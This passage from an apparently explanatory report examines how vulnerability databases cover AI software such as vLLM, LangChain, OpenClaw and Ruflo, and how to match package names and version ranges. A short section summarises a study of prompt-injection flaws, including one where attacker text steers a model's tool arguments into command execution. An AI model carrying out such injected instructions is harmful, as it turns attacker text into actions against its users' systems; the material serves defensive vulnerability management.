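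Dulaunoy's view works for an operator only if their scanner reads GitHub's identifiers. Gooding says most corporate scanners and compliance tools are designed around CVE, so Bressers's argument is stronger for their users. Maintainers risk little by requesting a CVE number. According to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, GitHub will write and publish the CVE record for free if they request one on the advisory. Still, requesting 200 in three weeks would have been a lot of extra administrative work for a new project.

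Some of OpenClaw's advisories did later receive CVE IDs. On 10 March the project's security page had 255 advisories. By then the security engineer Jerry Gamblin had built a tracker to compare them with the CVE list. A copy from the next morning, cnb.cool's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), lists 81 published CVE records, or about one for every three advisories, although the heading above them gives the number as 11. Of the 81 records, 46 date from 5 March. VulnCheck issued at least some of those 46, including GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026), and their similar titles suggest that it issued most of them. It was still assigning CVE IDs to OpenClaw flaws in June, when it updated the record in GCVE's *CVE-2026-53838* (2026).

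Warnings were sometimes published before the flaws had CVE numbers. Germany's federal cybersecurity office issued a notice about several OpenClaw flaws at the end of March, and the revision history in CIRCL's *OpenClaw* (2026) shows that CVE numbers were added a day later and again about three weeks after that. Anyone who searched the first version by CVE number would have missed the flaws whose numbers were added later.

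Later totals differ. Radical Notion gives 680 CVE records for OpenClaw and related products. Another site, *openclaw — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, gives 581 entries and 428 CVEs, but it describes OpenClaw as a threat-intelligence platform, so its figures are less reliable. Kodem's *openclaw vulnerabilities* still lists several high-severity flaws only under GitHub identifiers. None of these counts tracks the original 170 advisories, and it remains unclear how many of those eventually received CVE IDs.

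Even a CVE ID may not be enough for a scanner that relies on NVD. Radical Notion lists no OpenClaw flaws as being in the KEV catalogue, so NIST would have to prioritize these records on one of its other two grounds. Gamblin added fixed versions to his tracker after other researchers warned that readers were mistaking the large number of advisories for hundreds of unpatched flaws in OpenClaw.

### Does GitHub review only 8 per cent of its advisories?

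Gooding's article gives a second reason to worry about GitHub's database, its backlog of unreviewed advisories. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 288,604 advisories in August 2025, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563 (8.2 per cent). An earlier investigation at the University of California, Irvine had estimated that GitHub would need about 95 years to clear the backlog. Dependabot ignores unreviewed advisories, so the backlog would be alarming if it consisted of unexamined flaws in PyPI and npm packages.

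The unreviewed advisories in GitHub's database come from NVD, which covers phones, routers, office programs and everything else with a CVE ID. GitHub fully reviews an advisory only if it affects a package in one of its 12 supported ecosystems, which include PyPI and npm. GitHub says its curators have already looked at most of the unreviewed entries and found no such package. Those entries will stay unreviewed, so the 95-year estimate is wrong to count them as waiting for review.

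GitHub's yearly figures support this explanation. The number of unreviewed entries rose from 1,978 at the end of 2021 to 177,369 a year later, which looks like a bulk import of old CVE records. GitHub has also searched older flaws for any that affect supported packages. It reviewed 2,093 older flaws in 2024 and 367 in 2025, because it was running out of them. Reviews of newly reported flaws rose 19 per cent in 2025.

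Reviewed advisories totalled 4,101 that year. About 17 per cent (roughly 700) concerned PyPI packages and 15 per cent (roughly 600) concerned npm packages. These are much better measures of GitHub's coverage of AI software than the 8 per cent figure, which depends mostly on how many flaws people find in unrelated products.

GitHub is describing its own work here, and an internal review found that its coverage of Go packages was inconsistent. GitHub ran campaigns in 2025 to find the missing advisories. It also asks users to report any unreviewed entry that affects a supported package. An independent check of a random sample of unreviewed entries would give a better estimate of how many such mistakes remain for PyPI and npm.

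Delay is another problem. Segal and colleagues distinguish a fast route, mostly for advisories that maintainers publish on GitHub, from a slow one for flaws that appear first in NVD. vLLM's maintainers use GitHub advisories, so vLLM flaws normally take the fast route. Dependabot users may wait longer for an alert if a researcher gets a CVE ID for a flaw in a Python package from a CNA other than GitHub and the package's maintainers publish no advisory. An advisory published on a project's own page may not be in GitHub's main database yet, so Gamblin's tracker checks both.

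The gap is more lasting for software outside the supported ecosystems. Any maintainer on GitHub can request a CVE ID, whatever registry they use, and 1,480 of the 2,903 CVE records that GitHub published in 2025 affected no supported ecosystem. People mostly download llama.cpp, for example, as source code or a finished build rather than through one of these registries, so the absence of Dependabot alerts for it isn't evidence that it has no flaws.

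### What 295 advisories contain

Shifat and colleagues found 295 advisories in GitHub's database by keyword. Of these, 226 concerned 84 packages that they classed as LLM-associated. These packages, such as vLLM, would lose their main purpose without language models. Another 34 advisories concerned 16 general tools that language-model systems often use, such as the Milvus database. The remaining 35 concerned largely unrelated software.

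The totals by registry are as follows:

| Registry | Advisories | Critical or high severity | No fix when collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 162 | 100 | 30 |
| npm | 96 | 74 | 18 |
| Go | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Packagist (PHP) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Maven (Java) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| crates.io (Rust) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The rows add up to 296, perhaps because one advisory covers packages in two registries. PyPI and npm account for 87 per cent of that total. In 59 cases no fix was available when the researchers collected the data, so an operator who received an alert could only have disabled a feature, restricted access or stopped using the package.

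The advisories contained 99 CWE types. Code injection, command injection and deserialization flaws were the most common, followed by operating-system command injection and cross-site scripting, with 19 each, and path traversal, with 18. Web developers have dealt for decades with cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, and path traversal, which gives access to files outside the permitted folder.

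Shifat and colleagues also wanted to know what part the language model played in each flaw, so two of them labelled a random 100 of the 260 relevant advisories with OWASP's ten risk categories for language-model applications. An advisory could have several labels:

- supply chain: 44
- excessive agency, where a model has more permissions than it needs: 20
- prompt injection, where text from an attacker changes the model's behaviour: 18
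- disclosure of sensitive information: 17
- unbounded consumption of resources: 17
- unsafe handling of model output: 12
- poisoning of data or models: 7
- weaknesses in vectors and embeddings: 1

The study found no cases of misinformation or leaked system prompts. The two annotators agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect). The supply-chain figure is hard to interpret, however, because OWASP's category includes risks from any dependency, and a flaw in almost any AI library is a dependency risk for the people who install it.

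Combinations of labels are more informative. Seven advisories had the labels for prompt injection, unsafe output handling and excessive agency together. In one, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, an attacker's text influences the arguments a model gives to a tool, and the software passes those arguments to a place where they can run as commands. A conventional command-injection label describes only that last step.

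GitHub's advisories have no field to mark AI software or to describe how an attack passes through a model. A scanner can match the package without the attack information, but someone deciding whether the help-desk assistant is exposed needs it. For now, they can find it only in the advisory's text, if the writer included it.

Shifat and colleagues drew all 295 cases from GitHub's database, so their study can't show how many AI flaws that database omits. The study also ended in January 2026, just before OpenClaw began publishing advisories in large numbers. By 10 March, that one project had published almost as many as the researchers had found in a year.

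### Which sources to combine

For the help-desk system, OSV is the best main source. It identifies software by package name and version, which the inventory already has, and it covers PyPI, npm and the Linux distributions commonly found in container images. It also includes advisories that have no CVE ID, such as the January 2026 one that extended the range of affected versions for vLLM's embedding flaw. A team that uses Dependabot will also receive GitHub's reviewed advisories, but much of their content will duplicate OSV.

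The team should also follow the security pages and release notes of its three most important programs, vLLM, LangChain and the MCP server. New advisories can appear there before they reach any shared database, and release notes are sometimes the only public sign of a fix. This is manageable for three programs but would take too much time for hundreds of indirect dependencies.

For software outside the package registries, such as llama.cpp or a graphics driver, the CVE list is a better starting point than NVD's CPE names. The list includes product and version information from the CNA even when NIST hasn't scheduled the record for enrichment. The administrator may have to search under several names, as with OpenClaw, Moltbot and Clawdbot, and should also check the vendor's security notices.

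NVD is still worth including for operating systems, firmware and network equipment, where its coverage is broadest. For Python and npm packages it is at most a second source, and if a record is marked "not scheduled", someone should read the CNA's entry. The KEV catalogue is short and easy to check automatically. A match there means attackers have already used the flaw, so it should take priority.

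EUVD and GCVE can wait unless the organisation has European reporting duties or a supplier publishes vulnerabilities in its products there first. If a team does add them, its tools need to match EUVD and GCVE IDs to the corresponding CVE IDs, or the extra sources will mostly produce duplicate alerts.

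## Matching component names to database entries

A search of OSV for `pkg:pypi/vllm` works because the inventory and the database use the same name. LangChain is harder to match because its developers publish dozens of packages, some for Python and some for JavaScript, and databases don't label them consistently. Other AI projects have changed their names or split in two.

### One package, four names

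`langchain-core` is the Python package that contains LangChain's basic components. An administrator could meet it under any of these names:

| Type of name | Name |
|---|---|
| purl | `pkg:pypi/langchain-core` |
| CPE | `cpe:2.3:a:langchain:langchain_core:*:*:*:*:*:python:*:*` |
| Source repository | `langchain-ai/langchain` on GitHub |
| Package in a Chainguard container image | `pkg:apk/chainguard/py3.13-langchain-core` |

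A package URL (purl) combines a package's name with its registry, because each registry guarantees unique names only among its own packages. For example, `file` 5.3 is one program on npm and a different one on RubyGems (AboutCode, 2023).

In a CPE name, by contrast, a person chose the vendor and product, so a program can't reliably work them out from the package name. For example, gumslone points out in *laravel-purl2cpe* that the JavaScript library `chart.js` has the vendor `chartjs`. *sw id research*, a project that tried to translate between the two schemes, found only nine CPE names with `pypi` as the vendor. Some flaws in the Python web framework Django had Ubuntu CPE names, and a search for Ubuntu would return many flaws unrelated to Django.

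Converting a CPE name to a purl is no easier. GCVE links the CPE name `langchain:langchain` to four purls: a PyPI package, an npm package, the project's former GitHub address and a copy on SourceForge. The PyPI and npm packages contain different code in different languages.

A repository can hold the source code of many packages. A container image can also include many packages, and its name usually indicates little about them. Chainguard's *CGA-pmw9-96jx-62vm* concerns a LangChain flaw in a package called `librechat-compat`, so someone searching an image's package list for "langchain" could miss it.

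In a 2024 discussion of the purl specification, the developer pombredanne called automatic conversion from CPE "a lost cause" without a proper mapping. adulau, who started the discussion, wanted a directory that also recorded aliases, since vendors and products often change their names. *sw id research* found that only about two thirds of OSV's Python entries had a CVE ID, so even a perfect mapping wouldn't make NVD sufficient for Python software.

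### What a search for "langchain" returns

Suppose the help-desk assistant uses the Python package `langchain`. GCVE lists 14 CVE records under `langchain:langchain`, and at least two of them are about other packages. CVE-2024-7042 is a flaw in the JavaScript version. CVE-2026-34070 is in `langchain-core`, which the assistant probably also has, since `langchain` depends on it. But a scanner that used this CPE name would compare the fixed version of `langchain-core`, 1.2.22, with the installed version of `langchain`, which is numbered separately.

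The search also misses seven records that GCVE lists under `langchain-ai:langchain`, including one from June 2026. Only CVE-2026-34070 appears under both names. GCVE probably took the second vendor name from the CVE records, where GitHub uses `langchain-ai`. For CVE-2025-8709, GCVE's *Langchain Ai/Langchain* shows another spelling, with the repository's full name as the product.

The smaller packages have similar problems:

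- `langchain_community` is the product name for CVE-2024-2057, a flaw in a Python file, according to the vulnerability list *LangChain*. cve.yack.one's *Langchain Community* uses the same label for a flaw in the npm package `@langchain/community`.
- `langchain-experimental` has four CVE records in GCVE's *Langchain Experimental*, which links the name to the whole GitHub repository. NVD's product list also has a spelling with an underscore, and GCVE's *LangChain Experimental 0.0.1 Release Candidate 1 for Python* has no purl for it.

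These duplicates can inflate totals. CVEFeed counted 48 CVEs for the vendor LangChain by adding up its product rows. Two of the rows were called "Langchain experimental". Both rows had four CVEs and the same latest date, so the total probably counts the same four flaws twice.

Searching by repository can return far too many packages. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists releases of 38 packages as affected by a flaw in `langchain-core`. The list includes `langchain-openai`, `langchain-huggingface` and a package of tests. LangChain's developers tag each release in the shared repository, and every tag captures the source code of all the packages at that moment. OSV's conversion seems to have treated each tag from the affected period as an affected release.

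A company name is even less specific. Hugging Face publishes `transformers`, `diffusers`, `datasets` and many other packages, but `langchain-huggingface` comes from LangChain's developers. If an inventory entry says only "Hugging Face", somebody has to find out which packages are in use before searching for known vulnerabilities.

### CVE-2025-68665 and its Python counterpart

LangChain can save its objects as text and load them later. It marks its own objects with the key `lc`, but it didn't escape that key in user data. An attacker could therefore hide a fake LangChain object in ordinary input, and the program would treat it as genuine when loading the text. In the JavaScript version, this could expose secrets stored in environment variables if the `secretsFromEnv` setting was on, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025).

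The Python and JavaScript versions had the same mistake. GitHub published a separate CVE record for each on 23 December 2025, less than nine minutes apart:

| Package | Registry | CVE ID | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `langchain-core` | PyPI | CVE-2025-68664 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| `@langchain/core` | npm | CVE-2025-68665 | 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 |
| `langchain` | npm | CVE-2025-68665 | 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 |

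The two records have nearly identical titles, but a scanner that merged them as duplicates would give wrong results, because version 0.3.80 of the core package is vulnerable on PyPI and fixed on npm. People can confuse the records too. Averlon's page on the JavaScript flaw, *CVE-2025-68665*, has the Python package's name, "langchain-core", in its title.

The official JavaScript record is also hard to match automatically. The CVE Program's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) lists the product as `langchainjs`, which is the name of the repository, not of either npm package. The description names both packages, but the list of affected products includes their names only inside version strings, such as `@langchain/core >= 1.0.0, < 1.1.8`.

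OSV's converter couldn't parse those strings correctly. OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) is attached to the GitHub repository and marks three of the four version strings as unresolved. It lists the fourth, `@langchain/core < 0.3.80`, among the affected versions, as if the whole string were a version number. A scanner that searched this entry for either npm package would find nothing.

Other records of the flaw have the missing information. GitHub's advisory, GHSA-r399-636x-v7f6, is an npm advisory, and GitLab has one page for `@langchain/core` and another for `langchain`. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) reproduces NVD's CPE names for the two packages, `langchain:langchain\/core` and `langchain:langchain.js`. A scanner would need a table to connect `langchain:langchain\/core` to npm, and GCVE's *Langchain/Core* has no purl for it.

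Mandl and Mandl describe this kind of loss in general terms. A CVE record doesn't have to list every affected package, and each database that copies the record converts it to its own names and version rules. They conclude that these schemes can't always be mapped to one another unambiguously. Their paper is conceptual, so it explains how a scanner could miss the LangChain flaw but doesn't measure how often scanners miss flaws this way.

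### Renamed and forked projects

OpenClaw's npm package was once named `clawdbot`. CVE-2026-25253, which lets a malicious link steal a user's access token, dates from around the time the name changed. GCVE (2026) reproduces a CVE record with the product name `OpenClaw` and the purl `pkg:npm/clawdbot`. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) lists only `clawdbot` as affected, while Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) lists the flaw under `openclaw`.

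Anyone who still runs `clawdbot` may miss later flaws. OSV's *GHSA-7vwx-582j-j332* (2026), published two weeks afterwards, concerns an access token leak through the Microsoft Teams extension. It lists only `openclaw` as affected, in all versions before 2026.2.1. The `clawdbot` package may well contain the same code, but an exact purl search for it would not return this advisory.

Some databases list later flaws under the old package name. Sonatype (2026) does so for an authentication flaw, and GitLab's *GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj* (2026) does so for a denial-of-service flaw. On its page for `clawdbot`, GitLab states that no solution is available but links to the OpenClaw 2026.2.14 release. That release probably contains the fix, and users can get it only by switching to the new package.

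Searching by product name can also miss entries. According to the tracker copied on cnb.cool, CVE-2026-24763 has `clawdbot` as both vendor and product, and CVE-2026-28474 has the product name `nextcloud-talk`, after the affected plug-in. The tracker's recommended search terms are `openclaw`, `clawdbot`, `moltbot`, `clawhub` and both npm purls.

Ruflo, a platform for running groups of AI agents, was formerly called Claude Flow (SC Media, *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering*). *Security Disclosure* (Chenoweth and Chenoweth, 2026) gives its npm name as `claude-flow`. Another name, `@claude-flow/cli`, was still in use in May 2026, when Snyk's *Claude Flow CLI* (2026) examined instructions telling an agent to download the package with `npx`.

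In July 2026 Ruflo received CVE-2026-59726, with the maximum severity score of 10. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), the default Docker deployment let anyone on the network run commands through an MCP connection without logging in. HOL found no package mapping for the flaw, while Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting ruflo package* (2026) lists the npm package `ruflo` before 3.16.3. Matching on the npm package could miss someone who deployed Ruflo with Docker and has no npm entry in their inventory. It could also flag someone who installed only the npm package and never started the vulnerable service.

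Forks need different treatment from renamed projects. Microsoft's agent framework AutoGen split in late 2024, when some of its original developers started AG2 from the same code. AG2's developers publish it on PyPI as `ag2` and `autogen`, whereas Microsoft uses names such as `autogen-agentchat` and `autogen-core`. A flaw in code from before the split could affect both projects, but a newer flaw might affect only one. If a record names one fork, somebody should check whether the other contains the vulnerable code.

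### A matching procedure

A team can combine the different kinds of name in four steps:

1. Search for the exact purl in databases that use package names.
2. Search for any other purls that an alias table links to the component.
3. Search for its CPE names, and for the vendor and product names in CVE records.
4. Search the text of records for its current and former names, and have a person read the results.

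The team should do all four steps for every component, even if an earlier step has already found a vulnerability. For example, searching for the exact purl for `clawdbot` returns CVE-2026-25253, but stopping there would miss the Teams flaw.

Dependency-Track also recommends a valid purl for every component. For the CPE names, SCANOSS's *purl2cpe* is a ready-made starting point, and gumslone's shortened copy of it has about 47,000 mappings. GCVE imports the same data but still has no purl for several LangChain names, so the team will have to add some rows of its own. For the components discussed here, they might look like this:

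| Installed package | Other package names | CPE or product names to search |
|---|---|---|
| `langchain-core` (PyPI) | `py3.13-langchain-core` (Chainguard) | `langchain:langchain_core` |
| `@langchain/core` (npm) | none | `langchain:langchain\/core`, `langchain-ai:langchainjs` |
| `clawdbot` (npm) | `openclaw` | `openclaw:openclaw`, `clawdbot:clawdbot` |
| `claude-flow` (npm) | `ruflo`, `@claude-flow/cli` | `ruvnet:ruflo` |

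Each row should also give the reason for the link (a rename, a fork or a repackaged copy) and the date someone last checked the row, because the names can change within weeks. According to the history in NVD's *CVE-2025-68664*, NVD's analysts first gave that vulnerability the CPE name `langchain:langchain` and later changed it to `langchain_core`.

An empty result may only mean that the name was wrong. Even a search with a valid purl can miss a relevant advisory, as happens with `clawdbot`, although Energy Central argues that purl removes this doubt. The team should save the names it searched with each result. Mandl and Mandl recommend also recording the databases and the time of the analysis, so that people can compare later scans.

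### Trying it on six components

This example uses an inventory of six packages and the six flaws below. A match is correct in this example if the record concerns the package it is matched to, or the same project under a new name, whatever version is installed.

| Installed package | Records it should match |
|---|---|
| `vllm` (PyPI) | CVE-2025-62164 |
| `langchain-core` (PyPI) | CVE-2025-68664 |
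| `langchain-huggingface` (PyPI) | none |
| `@langchain/core` (npm) | CVE-2025-68665 |
| `clawdbot` (npm) | CVE-2026-25253, GHSA-7vwx-582j-j332 |
| `claude-flow` (npm) | CVE-2026-59726 |

The methods give these results:

| Method | Correct | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for "vllm", "langchain", "clawdbot" and "claude-flow" | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CPE name guessed from the package name | 1 | 0 | 5 |
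| Exact purl | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Exact purl and alias table | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| All four steps, before human review | 6 | 4 | 0 |

All four false matches come from searching for "langchain". That search returns the JavaScript flaw for the Python core package, the Python flaw for the JavaScript one, and both flaws for `langchain-huggingface`. A narrower search for "langchain-core" would be no better, because the official description of the Python flaw doesn't contain that name.

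Guessing the CPE name works only for vLLM, whose vendor and product are both `vllm`. Searching by exact purl misses the Teams and Ruflo flaws because both records use the projects' new names. The alias table finds the Teams flaw and would also find the Ruflo flaw in Snyk's data. However, the count is based on a database like HOL's, with no package mapping, so the Ruflo flaw is not matched until the search by product name.

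Most of these records have unusually awkward names, so a typical inventory should produce fewer misses. A reviewer can also reject the four false matches quickly by checking the registry and package name in GitHub's or GitLab's advisory as well as the title.

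## Matching installed versions to affected ranges

A vulnerability record matters only if the installed version falls inside its affected range. The six-package example counted matches as correct without checking this. For `langchain-core`, the check takes more than one comparison because LangChain's developers fixed CVE-2025-68664 in two releases, 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

### The OSV algorithm

OSV's format stores an affected range as a list of events. An `introduced` event gives the version where the flaw begins, and a `fixed` event gives the first version without it. If no fix exists yet, the record can use `last_affected`, the newest version known to have the flaw. Chang and Cox (2026), in *Open Source Vulnerability format*, give the procedure for evaluating a record:

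1. Keep only the parts of the record that concern the installed package.
2. If the record has an explicit list of affected versions and the installed version is on it, the answer is "affected".
3. Otherwise take each range in turn, sort its events from the lowest version to the highest, and start from "not affected".
4. Go through the events in order. If the installed version is equal to or later than an `introduced` version, change the answer to "affected". If it is equal to or later than a `fixed` version, change the answer to "not affected". For `last_affected`, change it to "not affected" only if the installed version is later.
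5. If the answer is "affected" after the last event of any range, the record matches.

A range can also have a `limit` event, which matters mostly for Git commits.

The explicit list lets a scanner check a version without knowing how a particular registry sorts version numbers. But every version on the list counts as affected, even one that was added by mistake and that the ranges correctly exclude.

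### CVE-2025-68664 and its two fixed versions

The package has to be right before the numbers mean anything. The official CVE record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), has the correct ranges but gives the product as `langchain`, a separate package. The project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), names `langchain-core`. It gives two ranges, so a version *v* is affected if

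0 ≤ *v* < 0.3.81, or 1.0.0 ≤ *v* < 1.2.5.

The lower bounds are 0 and 1.0.0. There are two ranges because LangChain's developers were still maintaining the 0.3 series after releasing 1.0.0, and they patched both series.

Suppose the help-desk assistant has `langchain-core` 1.2.4. The advisory keeps the two ranges apart, but the result is the same if all four events go into one sorted list:

| Event | Is 1.2.4 equal or later? | Answer so far |
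|---|---|---|
| introduced 0 | yes | affected |
| fixed 0.3.81 | yes | not affected |
| introduced 1.0.0 | yes | affected |
| fixed 1.2.5 | no | affected |

The assistant has the flaw. The answer for 0.3.81 changes to "not affected" at the second event and does not change again, because 0.3.81 is earlier than 1.0.0.

A scanner that tests against only one of the fixed versions gets some of these wrong:

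| Installed version | Both ranges | Only "before 1.2.5" | Only "before 0.3.81" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.80 | affected | affected | affected |
| 0.3.81 | not affected | affected (wrong) | not affected |
| 1.2.4 | affected | affected | not affected (wrong) |
| 1.2.5 | not affected | not affected | not affected |

The last column describes a real record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which is the Python community's entry for this flaw. In early July 2026, the entry had a single range, from 0 to 0.3.81. That range misses all 17 ordinary releases from 1.0.0 to 1.2.4, even though the entry's text is largely copied from the advisory.

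OSV's automatic conversion of the CVE record, the one that lists 38 packages, wrongly marks `langchain-core` 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7 as affected, although all three come after the fix. It also leaves out 1.0.0, which has the flaw. The converter probably looked in LangChain's shared repository for a release tagged 1.2.5 and found `langchain` 1.2.5 instead of `langchain-core` 1.2.5. That would explain why the affected versions of `langchain` stop at exactly 1.2.4. It would also explain the three extra versions of `langchain-core`, which had reached 1.2.7 by then.

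These entries all share a CVE ID, so a scanner may merge them. If it keeps only the Python entry, it misses version 1.2.4. If it accepts a match from any entry, it can flag version 1.2.6. The advisory from LangChain's maintainers is the best one to follow here because they know which packages they patched. Disagreements between merged records are also worth showing to a person.

Even the advisory's ranges could miss a vulnerable preview release. LangChain's developers published previews of `langchain` 1.0.0 under names such as 1.0.0a1. A preview of `langchain-core` with that number would sort after 0.3.81 and before 1.0.0, so neither range would include it. It would almost certainly have the flaw, since the final 1.0.0 did.

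### How version numbers sort

The algorithm depends on knowing which of two versions is later. Comparing them as text doesn't work. In text order 0.3.9 comes after 0.3.81, because 9 is greater than 8, so a scanner that sorted this way would treat the vulnerable 0.3.9 as patched. Each numbering scheme has its own rules:

| Scheme | Order from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Python versions | 1.3.0.dev1, 1.3.0a1, 1.3.0rc1, 1.3.0, 1.3.0.post1 |
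| Semantic versions | 1.3.0-alpha.1, 1.3.0-rc.1, 1.3.0, 1.3.1 |
| Calendar versions | 2026.1.29, 2026.2.1, 2026.2.14, 2026.10.1 |
| Build numbers | b999, b5000, b10000 |

Python's versioning rules compare each dot-separated part of a version as a whole number. If those parts are equal, development builds (`dev`) come first, then alpha, beta and release-candidate versions, then the ordinary release, and then post-releases, which usually correct a packaging mistake.

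Semantic versioning, which npm uses, has three numbers and an optional suffix after a hyphen. A version with a suffix is a pre-release and sorts before the same version without it. Under npm's rules, `1.2.5-1` therefore comes before `1.2.5`, but under Python's rules it is a post-release and comes after. If a record gives `1.2.5` as the fixed version, `1.2.5-1` counts as affected under npm's rules and fixed under Python's.

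OSV marks each range with its type. `SEMVER` means semantic versioning, and `ECOSYSTEM` means the registry's own rules. Chang and Cox recommend `ECOSYSTEM` where a registry encourages semantic versioning but doesn't enforce it.

Calendar versions such as OpenClaw's 2026.2.14 sort correctly if each part is compared as a number. But OpenClaw is an npm package, and npm treats a hyphenated suffix as a prerelease, so a correction published as 2026.2.14-1 would sort before the release it corrected. Calendar versions also can't be compared with versions from another scheme. For example, NVIDIA's `25.09` tag for its vLLM image can't be compared with vLLM's own version numbers.

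llama.cpp build numbers such as `b5000` are simple to compare once the scanner removes the `b`. Comparing one with a record that gives only a commit is harder, because someone has to look up which commit the build came from.

### Development builds and commits

Python orders development builds before their release, which can cause matching errors when a fix appears in a development build first. The Langflow flaw CVE-2026-33017 let anyone run code on a server by sending a crafted workflow to a public address. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) lists 1.8.1 as the last affected version and the development build 1.9.0.dev8 as the fixed version. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* (2026) lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

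There is also 1.8.2 to consider. In July the Russian magazine Xakep told readers to download the source code of 1.8.2 to see the flaw, and pointed to the vulnerable line. Xakep.ru's *Агент ноль-ноль-дырка. Разбираем CVE в популярном ИИ-инструменте Langflow* (2026) prints the number as CVE-2026-3301, but the flaw it describes is clearly the same one. Each way of writing the range therefore gives different results:

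| Installed version | Has the flaw? | `last_affected` 1.8.1 | `fixed` 1.9.0 | `fixed` 1.9.0.dev8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8.1 | yes | affected | affected | affected |
| 1.8.2 | yes | not affected (wrong) | affected | affected |
| 1.9.0.dev7 | probably | not affected (probably wrong) | affected | affected |
| 1.9.0.dev8 | no | not affected | affected (wrong) | not affected |
| 1.9.0 | no | not affected | not affected | not affected |

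A range that ends with `last_affected` is correct only if the next release has the fix. Chang and Cox warn that such ranges can hide vulnerable versions, and OSV's quality guidelines tell databases to prefer `fixed`. If the range ends with `fixed` 1.9.0 instead, the only error is a false alarm for people who already run the patched development build.

Langflow's maintainers published the advisory on 17 March 2026, and attacks began within 20 hours. Version 1.9.0 came out on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), so careful operators may have had little choice but to run a development build for those four weeks.

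An installation from a Git commit is even harder to match, because commit hashes have no order. LangChain's advisory links to two commits that fix CVE-2025-68664, whose hashes begin with `5ec0fa6` and `d9ec4c5`. If the help-desk team installed `langchain-core` from a commit whose hash begins with `a41c09e`, the hash doesn't show whether that commit includes the fix. The commit date doesn't show this either, because a developer can commit to an old branch months after somebody else has patched the main one.

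The answer is in the repository's history. Git can check whether one commit is an ancestor of another:

`git merge-base --is-ancestor 5ec0fa6 a41c09e`

If the command succeeds, the installed code includes that fix. If it fails, the team has to try the other fix commit too, because Git gives a fix a new hash when developers copy it to another branch (cherry-picking). The team needs a full clone of the repository because the installed package doesn't include the history.

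Chang and Cox require a record with `fixed` commits to list the copy of the fix on every patched branch, since a scanner would otherwise flag those branches as vulnerable. A `limit` event also avoids these false alarms, but it is riskier because it restricts the record to commits that lead up to the fix. In their example, a flaw begins at commit X and ends at commit Y. With `fixed`, the affected commits are X and A to F. With `limit`, they are only X, A, B and C, so a scanner would miss D, E and F, which are on branches that never received the fix.

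### Why ranges are wrong in the records themselves

Sorting versions correctly doesn't help if the affected range is wrong. People check the start of the range least. The person who writes a record usually knows which release has the fix, but finding the release that introduced the flaw means reading old code, so it is easier to write 0. OSV's page for PYSEC-2026-373 labels that value "Unknown introduced version / All previous versions are affected", which combines two different claims.

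Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, measured how often NVD's ranges start too early. They took 557 recent security fixes from 205 open-source C and C++ projects. Three of the researchers traced each flaw to the commit that introduced it. They then compared the first release containing that commit with the first affected version listed in NVD.

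Qi and colleagues found that NVD's range began earlier than it should have in 85 per cent of the records they compared. The largest gap was 9,765 days, or nearly 27 years. They suggest that NVD's analysts are being cautious, marking every earlier version as affected when the description gives only a fixed version.

The researchers reported 16 of the errors, in projects including the Linux kernel and ImageMagick, and NVD confirmed and corrected all of them. They didn't report the rest because NVD asks for public documentation of each error, with a working exploit or a detailed analysis of the code. The amount of work needed to correct one version number probably helps explain why such errors last.

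The 85 per cent figure needs some care because the comparison used only the flaws for which the researchers' automatic tool, D-SZZ, had found the same commit as the manual search. D-SZZ found the right commit for 72.71 per cent of the 557 flaws, so the comparison covered at most about 405, and these may have been the easier cases. The figure also treats a range that starts one release too early the same as one that starts decades too early. None of the projects was a Python or JavaScript package.

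The effect is probably smaller for AI software. A range that starts too early produces false alarms for people running old versions but does not affect someone running a release from shortly before the fix. vLLM and LangChain also have only a few years of releases that could be mislabeled. The error matters more to a team that has pinned an old release and is deciding whether to make a difficult upgrade.

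D-SZZ might eventually help databases fill in the start of an affected range. Older tools trace the lines that a fix deleted back to the commit that added them. That doesn't work when a fix only adds a missing check, as 87 of the 557 did. D-SZZ identifies the variable that the new check protects and traces the code that uses it. On two well-organised projects, tcpdump and Vim, it found 94.73 and 92.28 per cent of the affected versions, and at least 94 per cent of the versions it reported were correct. It currently supports only C and C++. LangChain's repository would also be a difficult test, since a commit there can belong to releases of dozens of packages.

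Backported fixes cause errors at the upper end of the range. In April 2026 the developers of Apache Tomcat, a Java web server, fixed CVE-2026-34486 in versions 11.0.21, 10.1.54 and 9.0.117, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). If a vulnerability record listed only 11.0.21 as the fixed version, a scanner using it would flag every patched server in the 10.1 and 9.0 series. Testing `langchain-core` 0.3.81 against 1.2.5 causes the same error.

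Backports in Linux distributions are harder to detect, because the distribution often changes only its own revision number and the upstream version still looks vulnerable. The distribution's own advisory lists the correct affected range for its package. In OSV's format, that advisory should list the original CVE ID under `upstream` instead of `aliases`, because the two records describe different packages. A scanner that treats the records as duplicates and keeps the PyPI range will flag a patched system package.

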